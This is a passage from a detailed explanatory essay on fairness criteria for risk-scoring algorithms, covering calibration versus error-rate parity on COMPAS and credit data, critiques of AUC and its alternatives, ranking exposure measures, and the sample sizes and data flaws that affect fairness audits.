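The opposing view focuses on people who will not reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that when one group's non-reoffenders score higher on average, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label adds a fixed length to a sentence, the average sentences of the two groups' non-reoffenders differ by that length times the difference in false positive rates. With twelve extra months and the two-score example's rates, *b*'s non-reoffenders would serve about five months more on average than *a*'s.

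On the COMPAS data, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times higher for Black non-reoffenders than for white ones. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a misdemeanour, the ratio was still 1.7. The disparity therefore also affects Black defendants with short records. This doesn't show that COMPAS treats equally risky people differently, because the tool may use other predictive information.

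Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, argue that a decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have unequal prospects. This principle helps show where the disagreement lies. If the fact that a person will reoffend justifies detention, then all non-reoffenders are equals and should face the same risk of detention or misranking. If a court's best estimate of the risk of reoffending justifies it, then people with the same estimated risk are equals, and a calibrated score used with one threshold treats them alike.

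Long thinks the first reading gets its appeal from cases without uncertainty. Suppose that 50 men and 100 women are all known to be short enough for a caving trip, but there is room for only 120. A fair lottery would give the men and the women the same chance of a place. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend, so can't run such a lottery among the people who won't. To equalise those people's chances across the two groups, the judge would have to use a different threshold for each group, and so treat people who look equally risky differently.

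This reply and the student example both take each person's evidence as given. Moving a paper to another section doesn't change what is written on it. But a defendant might have had fewer recorded arrests or a steadier job as a member of the other group, and would then have a reason to prefer being in that group. Random assignment rules out such an effect in the coin example, and Hedden acknowledges that race and gender, unlike rooms, influence people's features and behaviour.

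*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden in which Hertweck, Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coin example differs importantly from ordinary risk assessment because a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on what happened to other people with similar features.

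### What calibration leaves open

Critics also point out that calibration requires little. In the two-score example, a court could discard all its information except group membership and score everyone in *a* at 0.32 and everyone in *b* at 0.68. These scores are calibrated, but they don't distinguish between people in the same group. They also put everyone in *b* above everyone in *a*, so xAUC(*a*, *b*) falls from 0.50 to 0 and xAUC(*b*, *a*) rises to 1. Kallus and Zhou cite work showing that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups, which makes it a weak test of fairness.

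Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that calibration isn't enough, and describe how a bank could use calibrated scores to discriminate. Suppose Black and white applicants in the same postal district default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in districts with more defaults. A bank that scores people only by district will have calibrated scores, and can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants. American banks once did something similar, called redlining, which is now illegal. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, then treating people with similar risks similarly.

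Better information can also narrow the gap. Suppose a court learns something that divides the 80 high-scoring members of *b* into 40 with a risk of 1 and 40 with a risk of 0.6. The scores are still calibrated, xAUC(*a*, *b*) rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and the gap shrinks from 0.44 to 0.32. So a gap in a calibrated score doesn't prove unfair treatment, but it can show whom the missing information hurts. More information can also widen the gap. If nobody in the coin example could read the labels, everyone would score 0.5 and there would be no gap between the rooms. Reading the labels improves the predictions for both rooms but opens a gap of 0.20.

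A score that is calibrated for some groups may not be calibrated for others. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. Calibration can't hold in every group unless prediction is perfect. For instance, the people who will reoffend are a group, and a score calibrated within that group would have to give all of them a 100% chance of reoffending. Defenders of calibration therefore need to explain why some groups matter more than others.

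In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions whether fairness requires calibration, arguing that people don't normally think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Long gives a reason to care about calibration. If a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 unknowingly holds Black defendants to a stricter standard.

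### From calibrated scores to decisions

Even a score calibrated for the right groups can lead to decisions that look biased. If a bank applies a single threshold to calibrated scores, the share of approved borrowers who repay (the positive predictive value, or PPV) will usually differ between groups, because one group has more people far above the threshold. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett find the best rule that equalises both the PPV and the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. The rule may treat the groups differently and may use a lottery.

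One test uses American credit scores and counts people who don't default as positives. The most accurate decisions were correct 88.2% of the time. Among approved applicants, 91% of white people and 79% of Black people repaid. Among those refused, 20% of white people and 13% of Black people would have repaid. Under the new rule, 91% of approved applicants and 23% of refused applicants in each group would repay, and accuracy falls to 86.8%.

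The equality disadvantages Black applicants. Raising the repayment rate among those accepted from 79% to 91% requires a higher cutoff, so the bank refuses more Black applicants who would have repaid. No cutoff alone can produce the required shares for white applicants, so the rule includes some randomness. The rule therefore refuses some Black applicants who are at least as likely to repay as white applicants it accepts.

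On COMPAS, where the people selected are those predicted to reoffend, the most accurate rule selects every Black defendant with a score of 5 or more. The nearest simple threshold for white defendants is 6. Accuracy fell much less in a test that predicted Californians' incomes and compared men and women, from 81.9% to 81.7%.

The infra-marginality objection therefore applies to both predictive parity and error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel had made the same point about tools that sort people into a few categories, such as low, medium and high risk. Calibration of the underlying score is easier to defend than equal PPVs after thresholding.

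The method can also look for the rule closest to equalised odds among those that meet its conditions, and this rule is often nearly as accurate as the best one. Benger and Ligett warn that meeting the conditions exactly may be impossible with more than two groups.

### When the recorded outcomes are biased

So far both sides have assumed that the records correctly identify the positives. COMPAS was tested against rearrests, but judges want to know about crimes, and the police don't solve most of them. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, audits based on arrests may mislead.

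Suppose that in the two-score example police catch every reoffender in *b* but only 80% of those in *a*. The 20 members of *a* who score 0.8 all reoffend, but police arrest only 16 of them. In *b*, only 80% of people with that score reoffend. The score is biased against *b*, although it looks perfectly calibrated in the arrest records. The xAUC gap also does little to reveal the bias, because replacing arrests with true outcomes leaves xAUC(*a*, *b*) at 0.50 and raises xAUC(*b*, *a*) only from 0.94 to 0.97.

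Biased records weaken the claim that a gap only reflects risk, because the base rates and the calibration check both come from those records. But they don't show that equalising error rates or xAUCs is the right correction. Long agrees that COMPAS is probably miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending and argues for correcting that directly. The size of the correction depends on how often police miss offenders in each group, not on the groups' base rates. If police over-arrested a group with a low recorded rate, equalising false positive rates would move its threshold in the wrong direction.

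Corbett-Davies and Goel call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but they think the problem is worse for some outcomes than others. Among people who commit the same drug offences, police arrest Black and Hispanic people at higher rates than white people. For violent crime, the racial make-up of those arrested is close to what victims report, so the difference between 21% and 12% in their model may be largely real. In lending, the label is a missed payment, which is the event the bank wants to predict.

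Accurate records can still reflect past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that discrimination helped cause the differences in reoffending, but they say this doesn't make an estimate of someone's present risk wrong. Hedden compares the problem to a charge for driving into a city at rush hour, which takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. The city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate score unchanged and respond to the inequality through reparations, criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups.

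## Whether the area under the curve counts the right errors

Suppose the bank could correct one mistake in its ranking of the ten loan applicants. It could swap the defaulter at 80 with the repayer at 75, or the defaulter at 60 with the repayer at 50. Either swap corrects one of the 25 pairs and raises the AUC by 0.04. But if the bank makes three loans, only the first swap replaces a defaulter with a repayer, and if it makes seven, only the second does.

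The pairwise fairness criteria also don't account for where in the ranking errors occur. Two groups can have equal xAUCs even when one group's errors are near the bank's cutoff and affect who gets a loan, while the other group's are too far from it to change any decision. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to abandon AUC, restrict it to part of the curve, or replace it with a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

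### Ten cases in two orders

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues compare AUC with accuracy, the share of yes-or-no decisions that are correct. In their example, two models each rank five positives (+) and five negatives (−). Scores increase from left to right, and the bar marks the threshold.

- Model A: − − − + + | − − + + +
- Model B: + − − − − | + + + + −

Model A has an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 60%, while model B has an AUC of 0.64 and an accuracy of 80%. Model A makes four wrong decisions, all on cases near the middle of the ranking, and puts four pairs in the wrong order. Model B makes two wrong decisions, but it ranks one positive last and one negative first, which puts nine pairs in the wrong order. Accuracy counts each wrong decision once, however badly the case is misranked.

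A better threshold for model A removes model B's lead in accuracy. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues move A's threshold one place to the left, which raises its accuracy to 70%, and note that B is still ahead. Moving it two places raises A's accuracy to 80%, the same as B's. Their second pair of rankings is a stronger example because, even with the best threshold for each, the ranking with an AUC of 0.88 is 80% accurate and the one with an AUC of 0.84 is 90% accurate.

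They also estimate how much error a given AUC implies, assuming a model is equally likely to misclassify any set of cases. They apply this to PATTERN, which the US Department of Justice uses to predict whether federal prisoners will return to custody or be arrested again after release. For violent offences, 15% of people were positives and the AUC was 0.77 to 0.78, from which they infer an average error rate of about 7.5%. This is probably far too low, because if the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves with equal spreads, no threshold can bring the error rate below about 14% at that AUC and base rate.

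### Thresholds, risk categories and groups

Their second argument is that AUC hides a policy choice. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. With *n*₊ positives and *n*₋ negatives, the total cost at a threshold is

*n*₊C_FN(1 − TPR) + *n*₋C_FP FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On a smooth ROC curve, the cheapest threshold is where the slope equals *n*₋C_FP / (*n*₊C_FN). (The paper's version exchanges the two class sizes.) Anyone who picks a threshold therefore takes a position on how bad each error is. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the bank does best by lending only to the applicants at 95 and 90. The order of the other eight still contributes to the AUC.

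The Justice Department has changed PATTERN's thresholds several times, once partly to reduce racial disparities. These thresholds help determine which prisoners can earn credits towards early release, but changing them cannot affect the AUC.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues begin their argument about groups with tools that sort people into low, medium and high risk. They imagine a score that fits its three categories and ranks every positive above every negative. If a developer halves every score but leaves the category boundaries alone, medium-risk people drop to the lowest category and high-risk people to the middle one, yet the AUC is still 1. They infer that thresholds on a badly fitting score can also produce different accuracy in different racial groups. They rely on Kallus and Zhou for the conclusion that equal within-group AUCs don't show neutrality, and add that both the AUC and the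 ROC curve are poor guides to performance on a particular group, especially a small one.

The halving example changes everyone's scores in the same way, so it doesn't itself show a disparity between groups. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the claim in the paper's introduction that AUC is meaningless for assessing tools meant to reduce racial bias. A within-group AUC near 0.5 still shows that the score can't sort that group's members by risk.

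Even the narrower conclusion undermines some official claims. In 2020 the Justice Department called PATTERN neutral because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. The developers of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reported an AUC of 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others, and concluded that it predicted slightly better for the others. The figures support that conclusion, but neither this comparison nor the Justice Department's shows whether low-risk members of one group rank above high-risk members of another.

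### The reply

In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues (2024) accept many of these concerns but deny that AUC causes them. Ryan Baker also co-invented ABROCA.

Their best point is that accuracy is a bad standard for judging AUC. Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, and it gives high scores to useless predictions when positives are rare. A tool that predicted no violent rearrests would be correct for 85% of the people in PATTERN's data. The ten-case examples therefore show that AUC and accuracy measure different things, but not that accuracy is the better measure.

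Baker and colleagues also observe that reports for the public often use "accuracy" loosely to mean how well a model predicts, and that one report criticised by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues explains this in a footnote. This defence works for that report, but it doesn't justify the Justice Department's statement that PATTERN is "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs are about 15% higher. An AUC of 0.78 is 15% higher than one of 0.68, but its margin above 0.5, the AUC expected from chance, is 56% larger.

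The reply is half right about rare outcomes. Estimates of AUC become less certain when one class is small, but the AUC itself, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the base rate. Baker and colleagues go too far when they say that accuracy has no simple formula for a confidence interval. At a fixed threshold, accuracy is a proportion, and statisticians have several formulas for a proportion's confidence interval.

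Both sides reject universal cutoffs for a good AUC, such as 0.7. Baker and colleagues doubt that using them is common, since they find only one clear case in the paper. But Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues had compared several reports on government tools and found conflicting definitions of a good AUC.

Another reply is that accuracy and many other measures don't test calibration either. That is true, but halving every score while keeping the threshold would usually change accuracy at that threshold and would never change AUC. Baker and colleagues are more persuasive about a dropout prediction system in Wisconsin. It predicted well but had no effect on graduation rates, and choosing a different metric would not have made the schools' help more effective.

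They also defend AUC as a tool for choosing between models. A developer who compares whole curves or several metrics often finds that each model is best at something, so picking one requires a single number. A range of thresholds can matter even when an organisation plans to use only one, because new data may differ from the test data. This is a good reason to look beyond a single threshold, but not to include thresholds nobody would use. To exclude those, Baker and colleagues themselves suggest the partial AUC, described below.

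Their answer on fairness is weaker. They say that any overall measure can hide a difference between groups, and that a score with a high AUC is useful to an organisation that later sets a separate threshold for each group. But an organisation can't do that where the law requires a common threshold. They also recommend ABROCA, which can't detect a constant added to one group's scores, so Kallus and Zhou's objection stands.

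### Costs that change with the model

The statistician David Hand raised a deeper objection in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009). He argued that AUC is incoherent because it weighs false positives against false negatives differently for different models.

An analyst who doesn't know how much worse one kind of error is than the other can give each possible severity ratio a weight, find the threshold that minimizes loss for each ratio, and take the weighted average of the losses. Hand proved that, for a concave ROC curve, AUC amounts to such an average, with the thresholds distributed like the scores of all the cases. If the two severities are scaled to sum to 2 and π is the base rate, the average loss is 4π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). But because each model has its own distribution of scores, AUC weights the severity ratios differently for each model. Hand likens this to measuring two people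 with rulers whose units depend on the people's heights.

If scores are calibrated and a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, the best threshold is 0.8. Suppose one model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and another's from 0.4 to 0.6. The first model's AUC puts 20% of its weight on cost ratios above four to one, while the second's puts none there. A bank that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would therefore learn little from comparing the two AUCs. The same problem arises if these are the scores of two groups under one model, because their within-group AUCs then reflect different cost ratios.

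Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model. Hand suggested reporting it once with weights that reflect the researcher's own beliefs and once with a standard set that gives the most weight to cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) later proposed an asymmetric standard set for data in which one class is rarer.

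Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011) that the objection doesn't apply to the original meaning of AUC, the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative. That probability doesn't depend on how errors are weighted, and it means the same thing for every model. The objection applies only when someone treats AUC as an average over decisions, and even then only if they assume that the decision-maker always chooses the threshold that minimizes loss.

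They drop that assumption. Let the threshold be the score of a randomly chosen case, and let the relative importance of the two errors, after allowing for base rates, be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the threshold doesn't depend on the costs, the expected loss is

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

These weights are the same for every model, so the incoherence disappears. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the thresholds are badly placed. Flach and colleagues consider Hand's assumption too optimistic, since users may not know the best threshold, and the best one on old data may not be best on new data. Their own assumption is too pessimistic for a bank that knows its costs and sets its threshold accordingly. A year later, the same three researchers (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) sensibly recommended matching the performance measure to how the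 user will choose the threshold.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, restated the objection without mentioning costs, and accepted an exception. A clinic that can examine only a fixed share of its patients should let the threshold vary with the model, so AUC is coherent there. It still treats every share, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. With all shares equally likely, the average share of positives that the clinic reaches is

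π/2 + (1 − π) AUC.

For the ten loan applicants, this average is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.64. It gives as much weight to a bank that can fund nine of the ten loans as to a bank that can fund only one. Hand and Anagnostopoulos think this equal weighting is rarely, if ever, appropriate.

An auditor can report an xAUC gap as a difference in the chances of being misranked despite Hand's objection. But an auditor who presents it as a summary of the error rates people will face needs to justify how it weights different thresholds.

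### Using part of the area

The partial AUC is the area under the curve over a chosen range of false positive rates. For rates from 0 to *f*, dividing this area by *f* gives the chance that a random positive outscores a random negative from the highest-scoring share *f* of negatives.

The partial AUC can detect differences that the full AUC misses. In the ABROCA example, two groups of repayers (R) and defaulters (D) were ranked, from the top, R R D D R R D D and D R R R R D D D, and both had an AUC of 0.75. With *f* = 0.25, only the highest-ranked defaulter in each group counts, and the partial AUCs are 0.5 and 0. With *f* = 0.5, the two highest-ranked defaulters count, and both partial AUCs are 0.5. The wider range hides the disparity at the top, so choosing the range is a policy decision, much like choosing a threshold.

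Like the within-group AUC, a partial AUC calculated within each group does not reflect differences between the groups' thresholds. An auditor can avoid this by comparing both groups' positives with the same set of high-scoring negatives. In Vogel and colleagues' example of the cautious bank, the groups had equal areas despite unequal treatment. When the comparison includes only defaulters who score above 0.72, creditworthy applicants from *a* outrank them 59% of the time and those from *b* 44% of the time, with ties counting half.

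### Precision and the group with more positives

Another alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), gives extra weight to the top without cutting the curve off. The curve plots precision, another name for the positive predictive value, against recall, another name for the true positive rate. Many researchers prefer AUPRC when positives are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers that claim it is better for such data, 167 of which cite no source.

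Their first theorem puts the two areas side by side. Let *t* be the score of a random positive and *F*(*t*) the share of all cases that score above it. Then

AUC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*)],

where E is the average over positives. Near the top of the list *F*(*t*) is small, so dividing by it makes false positives there count for more. Random scores have FPR(*t*) equal to *F*(*t*), which makes AUPRC equal to the base rate. A useless score therefore earns 0.05 in a group with 5% positives and 0.01 in a group with 1%, so comparing AUPRCs between groups is misleading unless their base rates match.

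The second theorem concerns a positive that ranks just below a negative. Correcting any such mistake adds the same amount to AUC, but it adds more to AUPRC if the mistake is higher in the list. An invented list of ten people shows what this can mean for groups. From the highest score to the lowest, the first five are from group *b* and the last five from group *a*:

− + + + − | − + − − −

Each group has one such mistake, in first and second place for *b* and in sixth and seventh for *a*. Fixing either one raises the overall AUC from 0.75 to 0.79. Averaging the precision at each positive's position gives an estimated AUPRC of 0.62. Fixing *b*'s mistake raises this to 0.75, but fixing *a*'s raises it only to 0.65. A developer guided by AUPRC would therefore fix *b*'s mistake first, even though that raises the AUC within *b* only from 0.50 to 0.67, while fixing *a*'s mistake would raise the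 AUC within *a* from 0.75 to 1.

McDermott and colleagues' third theorem generalises this. If the score is calibrated in one of two groups and that group's base rate approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable mistake to fix, as measured by AUPRC, lies entirely within the other group approaches 1. This is a limit result, so it doesn't establish how different the base rates have to be in practice.

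The researchers tested the effect on artificial data for two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1% and a starting AUC of about 0.85. In one test, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would most improve the chosen measure. In the other, they shuffled the scores slightly, moving them up to three places at a time, and kept the best of 15 shuffles at each of 25 steps. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with more positives in both tests, and in the second the other group's AUC fell. Choosing by AUC improved results for both groups. The second test is an extreme case because each group had only 100 people, so the group with the 1% base rate had about one positive on average.

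Real data gave weaker results. McDermott and colleagues trained many models on Adult, COMPAS, law school records and hospital records, and compared groups by sex and by race. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate more than models with a high overall AUC did. The results were mixed where base rates were similar, but AUPRC did favour that group more strongly where base rates differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the size of the effect correlated strongly with the difference in base rates (rank correlation 0.905). This is good evidence of a pattern, but none of the eight had base rates nearly as far apart as those in the artificial data.

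McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks such as picking molecules for expensive drug trials, where false positives are costly and fairness between groups isn't a concern. For sharing scarce resources among groups, they recommend AUC, but they say an ideal measure for that task would prioritize high-scoring mistakes within each group, which AUC doesn't do. A partial AUC calculated for each group comes closer, provided an auditor also checks comparisons between groups.

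### Exposure and the top of the list

In search results and recommendations, a position's value depends on how many people look at it, so top-of-list criteria check which groups appear in the first positions. One of them, FA\*IR, requires that the protected group not be significantly under-represented in the first item, the first two, the first three and so on. With a target of one half and a 5% significance level, a top ten with two protected candidates passes and one with a single protected candidate fails. The result does not depend on whether the candidates are positives. FA\*IR also sets no upper limit on the protected group's share, and *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that it can push protected candidates above equal representation.

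Exposure criteria instead weight each position by the attention it receives and add up the weights for each group. One version, by Singh and Joachims, requires every group to have the same average exposure per member. Another requires exposure in proportion to relevance, so that a group with 10% of the total relevance gets about 10% of the exposure.

These criteria can disagree with pairwise accuracy even about a perfect ranking. Suppose groups *a* and *b* each have one relevant item (the positive) and one irrelevant item, and the system ranks them like this:

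1. relevant item from *a*
2. relevant item from *b*
3. irrelevant item from *a*
4. irrelevant item from *b*

Every relevant item outranks every irrelevant one, so pairwise accuracy is 1 within and between the groups. Suppose half of the users who reach each item stop there. The four positions then get weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so *a* receives 0.625 and *b* receives 0.3125. Group *a* gets twice the exposure for the same relevance. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it includes no comparisons between two relevant items. The system could equalise exposure by alternating which group comes first, without lowering pairwise accuracy.

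The result depends heavily on the assumed behaviour of users. Raj and Ekstrand describe several schemes, including one that weights position *k* by 1/log₂ *k* and gives the first position the same weight as the second. Under that scheme, *a* gets only 9% more exposure than *b* from the same list. The result also depends on whether exposure is compared by difference or by ratio. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) considers two candidates from different groups who are equally likely to come first. The difference in their exposure averages zero, as it should, but the ratio averages about 1.11, which wrongly suggests a bias. Ratios also become infinite when one group has no items in the list.

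Exposure can be unfair to individuals as well. According to the survey, averaging relevance and exposure over a group can push a high-scoring person down the ranking if the rest of their group scores badly.

Raj and Ekstrand tested on real systems whether the choice of fairness measure matters. They compared four book recommenders, using a sample of 5,000 readers, and three sets of academic search systems, with between five and 23 systems in each set. The systems' fairness rankings often differed from one measure to another, and measures that agreed in one experiment often disagreed in another. Two exposure measures agreed most consistently. One has equal exposure in a single list as its target, and the other compares exposure with that of an ideal system, which shuffles equally relevant items. Two of the experiments had only four or five systems, so chance could account for some of the disagreement.

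The study provides little evidence about pairwise accuracy, since the researchers could calculate it only for the book recommenders. They recommend only measures that use exposure, partly because these measures can handle several groups, as well as items with mixed or uncertain group membership. They also note that pairwise accuracy cannot give more weight to the top positions. This is a serious limitation for a platform whose users rarely scroll past the first few results. It matters less for a hospital that will treat everyone above a cutoff, where being first on the list brings no more benefit than being tenth.

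## Estimating the criteria from real data

Two groups' figures will differ somewhat in any sample, even if the score ranks both groups equally well in the population. Whether a gap of 0.05 or 0.10 reflects a real difference depends on how many people it was calculated from, whether their recorded outcomes are accurate, and whether the auditor knows who belongs to which group.

### Counting people instead of pairs

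An auditor estimates xAUC(*a*, *b*) by counting correctly ordered pairs in a sample, just as with the ten loan applicants. With 50 positives from *a* and 4,000 negatives from *b*, there are 200,000 pairs. But these pairs come from only 4,050 people, and each positive appears in 4,000 pairs. If a few of the 50 positives happen to have unusually low scores, thousands of pairs are misordered. Adding more negatives gives a more precise estimate of how those 50 people rank against *b*'s negatives, but it doesn't reduce the error from sampling only 50 positives.

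Kallus and Zhou point to a method that allows for this, which DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. For each positive, the auditor calculates the share of negatives it outscores, and for each negative, the share of positives that outscore it. With *m* positives and *n* negatives, the standard error is

SE = √(*s*₊²/*m* + *s*₋²/*n*),

where *s*₊² is the variance of the positives' shares and *s*₋² the variance of the negatives'. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If one class is much smaller than the other, its term usually makes up most of the sum.

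Among the ten loan applicants, *a*'s two repayers outscore 50% and 0% of *b*'s defaulters, and *b*'s two defaulters rank below 0% and 50% of *a*'s repayers. Each set of proportions has a variance of 0.125, so the standard error is 0.35 and the interval around 0.25 runs from −0.44 to 0.94. When *b*'s repayers are compared with *a*'s defaulters, every pair is in the right order, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd for six people. The method needs larger samples, and it works badly when an AUC is close to 0 or 1.

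The two xAUCs in a gap use four separate sets of people, so their sampling errors are independent if the model was trained on other data. The standard error of the gap is then the square root of the sum of the two xAUCs' squared standard errors.

### What 50 positives can show

To plan an audit before collecting data, an analyst can use a formula from Hanley and McNeil that needs only the expected AUC, *A*, and the number of people in each class:

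SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

Here *Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore the same negative, and *Q*₂ the chance that one positive outscores two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With *A* = 0.75, the formula gives:

| Positives | Negatives | Pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
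| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 200,000 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 400,000 | 0.029 |

Having ten times as many negatives does not visibly change the standard error, while doubling the positives cuts it by more than a quarter. Treating the 200,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.001, which is forty times too small.

Suppose the small group, *a*, has 50 positives and 200 negatives, and the large group, *b*, has 1,000 positives and 4,000 negatives. If both xAUCs are about 0.75, their standard errors are 0.040 and 0.016, and the standard error of the gap between them is 0.043. The 50 positives in group *a* account for 85% of the gap's variance. An observed gap must reach 0.085 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and a true gap must be about 0.12 to have an 80% chance of being detected. An audit with these sample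 sizes would almost certainly detect a gap as large as COMPAS's (0.209), but it would miss one as small as Adult's (0.079) more than half the time.

On COMPAS, Kallus and Zhou report standard errors of 0.023 and 0.018 for the two xAUCs, close to the values of about 0.020 and 0.015 that Hanley and McNeil's formula gives for test sets of that size. On German credit, the standard errors are roughly twice as large. The gaps on COMPAS and Adult are about seven times their standard errors, and the gap on Framingham is 2.4 times its standard error. The German credit test set would need about 870 people instead of 300 to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.094, the size observed there. Splitting the same data 50 times, as Kallus and Zhou did, makes the results depend less on any one split but doesn't increase the number of people in the data.

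### Why ABROCA is never zero

A sampled xAUC gap is as likely to be too high as too low. This isn't true of ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, because every distance between the curves counts as positive. Two sampled curves almost never coincide, even if the population curves do, so chance alone makes ABROCA greater than zero.

Borchers and Baker simulated this effect by drawing scores for two equally large groups, with a true AUC of 0.8 in each and half the cases positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. With no true difference, the median ABROCA was 0.08 for a test set of 100 people, 0.04 for 500 and 0.03 for 1,000. For 100 people, the middle 95% of values began at 0.03, so a researcher who took that range as a confidence interval would wrongly conclude that the groups differed.

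ABROCA was higher still when 90% of people belonged to one group or had the same outcome, and highest when both were true. In large samples with a true difference in AUC, it approached that difference because the simulated curves didn't cross. Borchers and Baker note that ABROCA is most useful when the AUCs are similar and the curves cross, which is also when chance inflates it most.

Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, proposed a significance test for ABROCA. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA after each shuffle, and counts how often the shuffled value exceeds the original. In simulations with 1,000 cases in the test set, this method had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true AUCs differed by at least 0.1. Detecting a difference of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 cases. When 90% of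 cases were in one group or one outcome class, 2,000 weren't enough even for a difference of 0.1. Test sets in studies of higher education rarely exceed 2,000 cases, so Borchers suggests pooling data from several institutions.

Shuffling the group labels works less well when base rates differ. If 10% of a small group and 50% of a large one are positive, the shuffled small group contains far more positives than the real one. The shuffled curves are then too smooth, and the test produces too many false alarms. Shuffling the group labels separately among positives and among negatives would preserve the number of each in every group.

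Any summary that uses the largest difference between groups has the same upward bias. If all 16 AUCs for four groups have the same true value and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.04, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 0.14 on average. A test for pairwise equal opportunity should therefore compare the observed range with 0.14 rather than zero.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

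A larger sample doesn't help if it still lacks outcomes for people who were denied loans or detained. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants would be rearrested only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the reasons pretrial data are a poor test of fairness methods.

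Selective labels can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two groups have identical scores, with repayers as the positives:

| Score | Repayers in each group | Defaulters in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 | 50 |

Both xAUCs are 0.70. But the bank used to lend to everyone in *b* and refuse everyone in *a* who scored 1, so its records lack *a*'s 20 lowest-ranked repayers and 50 lowest-ranked defaulters. An auditor using those records would calculate an xAUC(*a*, *b*) of 0.81 and an xAUC(*b*, *a*) of 0.49. The score would seem to favour *a*, the group the bank had treated more harshly. *a*'s within-group AUC would also fall, from 0.70 to 0.61, because the remaining scores cover a narrower range.

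If the auditor also drops *b*'s applicants with a score of 1, both xAUCs are 0.61 and the false gap disappears. This works only if past decisions depended solely on the score. A loan officer who also judged applicants in an interview may have approved repayers who differ from the ones refused. The correction also leaves the lowest scorers unaudited. A recommendation platform can avoid the problem by showing users random pairs of items, as Beutel and colleagues did, but a court can hardly release defendants at random.

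### Errors in the COMPAS data

ProPublica's COMPAS file contains a sampling mistake that went unnoticed for three years. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters correctly left out non-reoffenders they couldn't follow for two years, but kept 998 reoffenders who were also screened too late for a two-year follow-up. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The table shows the effect by race. Reoffenders are the positives, and "flagged" means a medium or high risk label.

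| Measure | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

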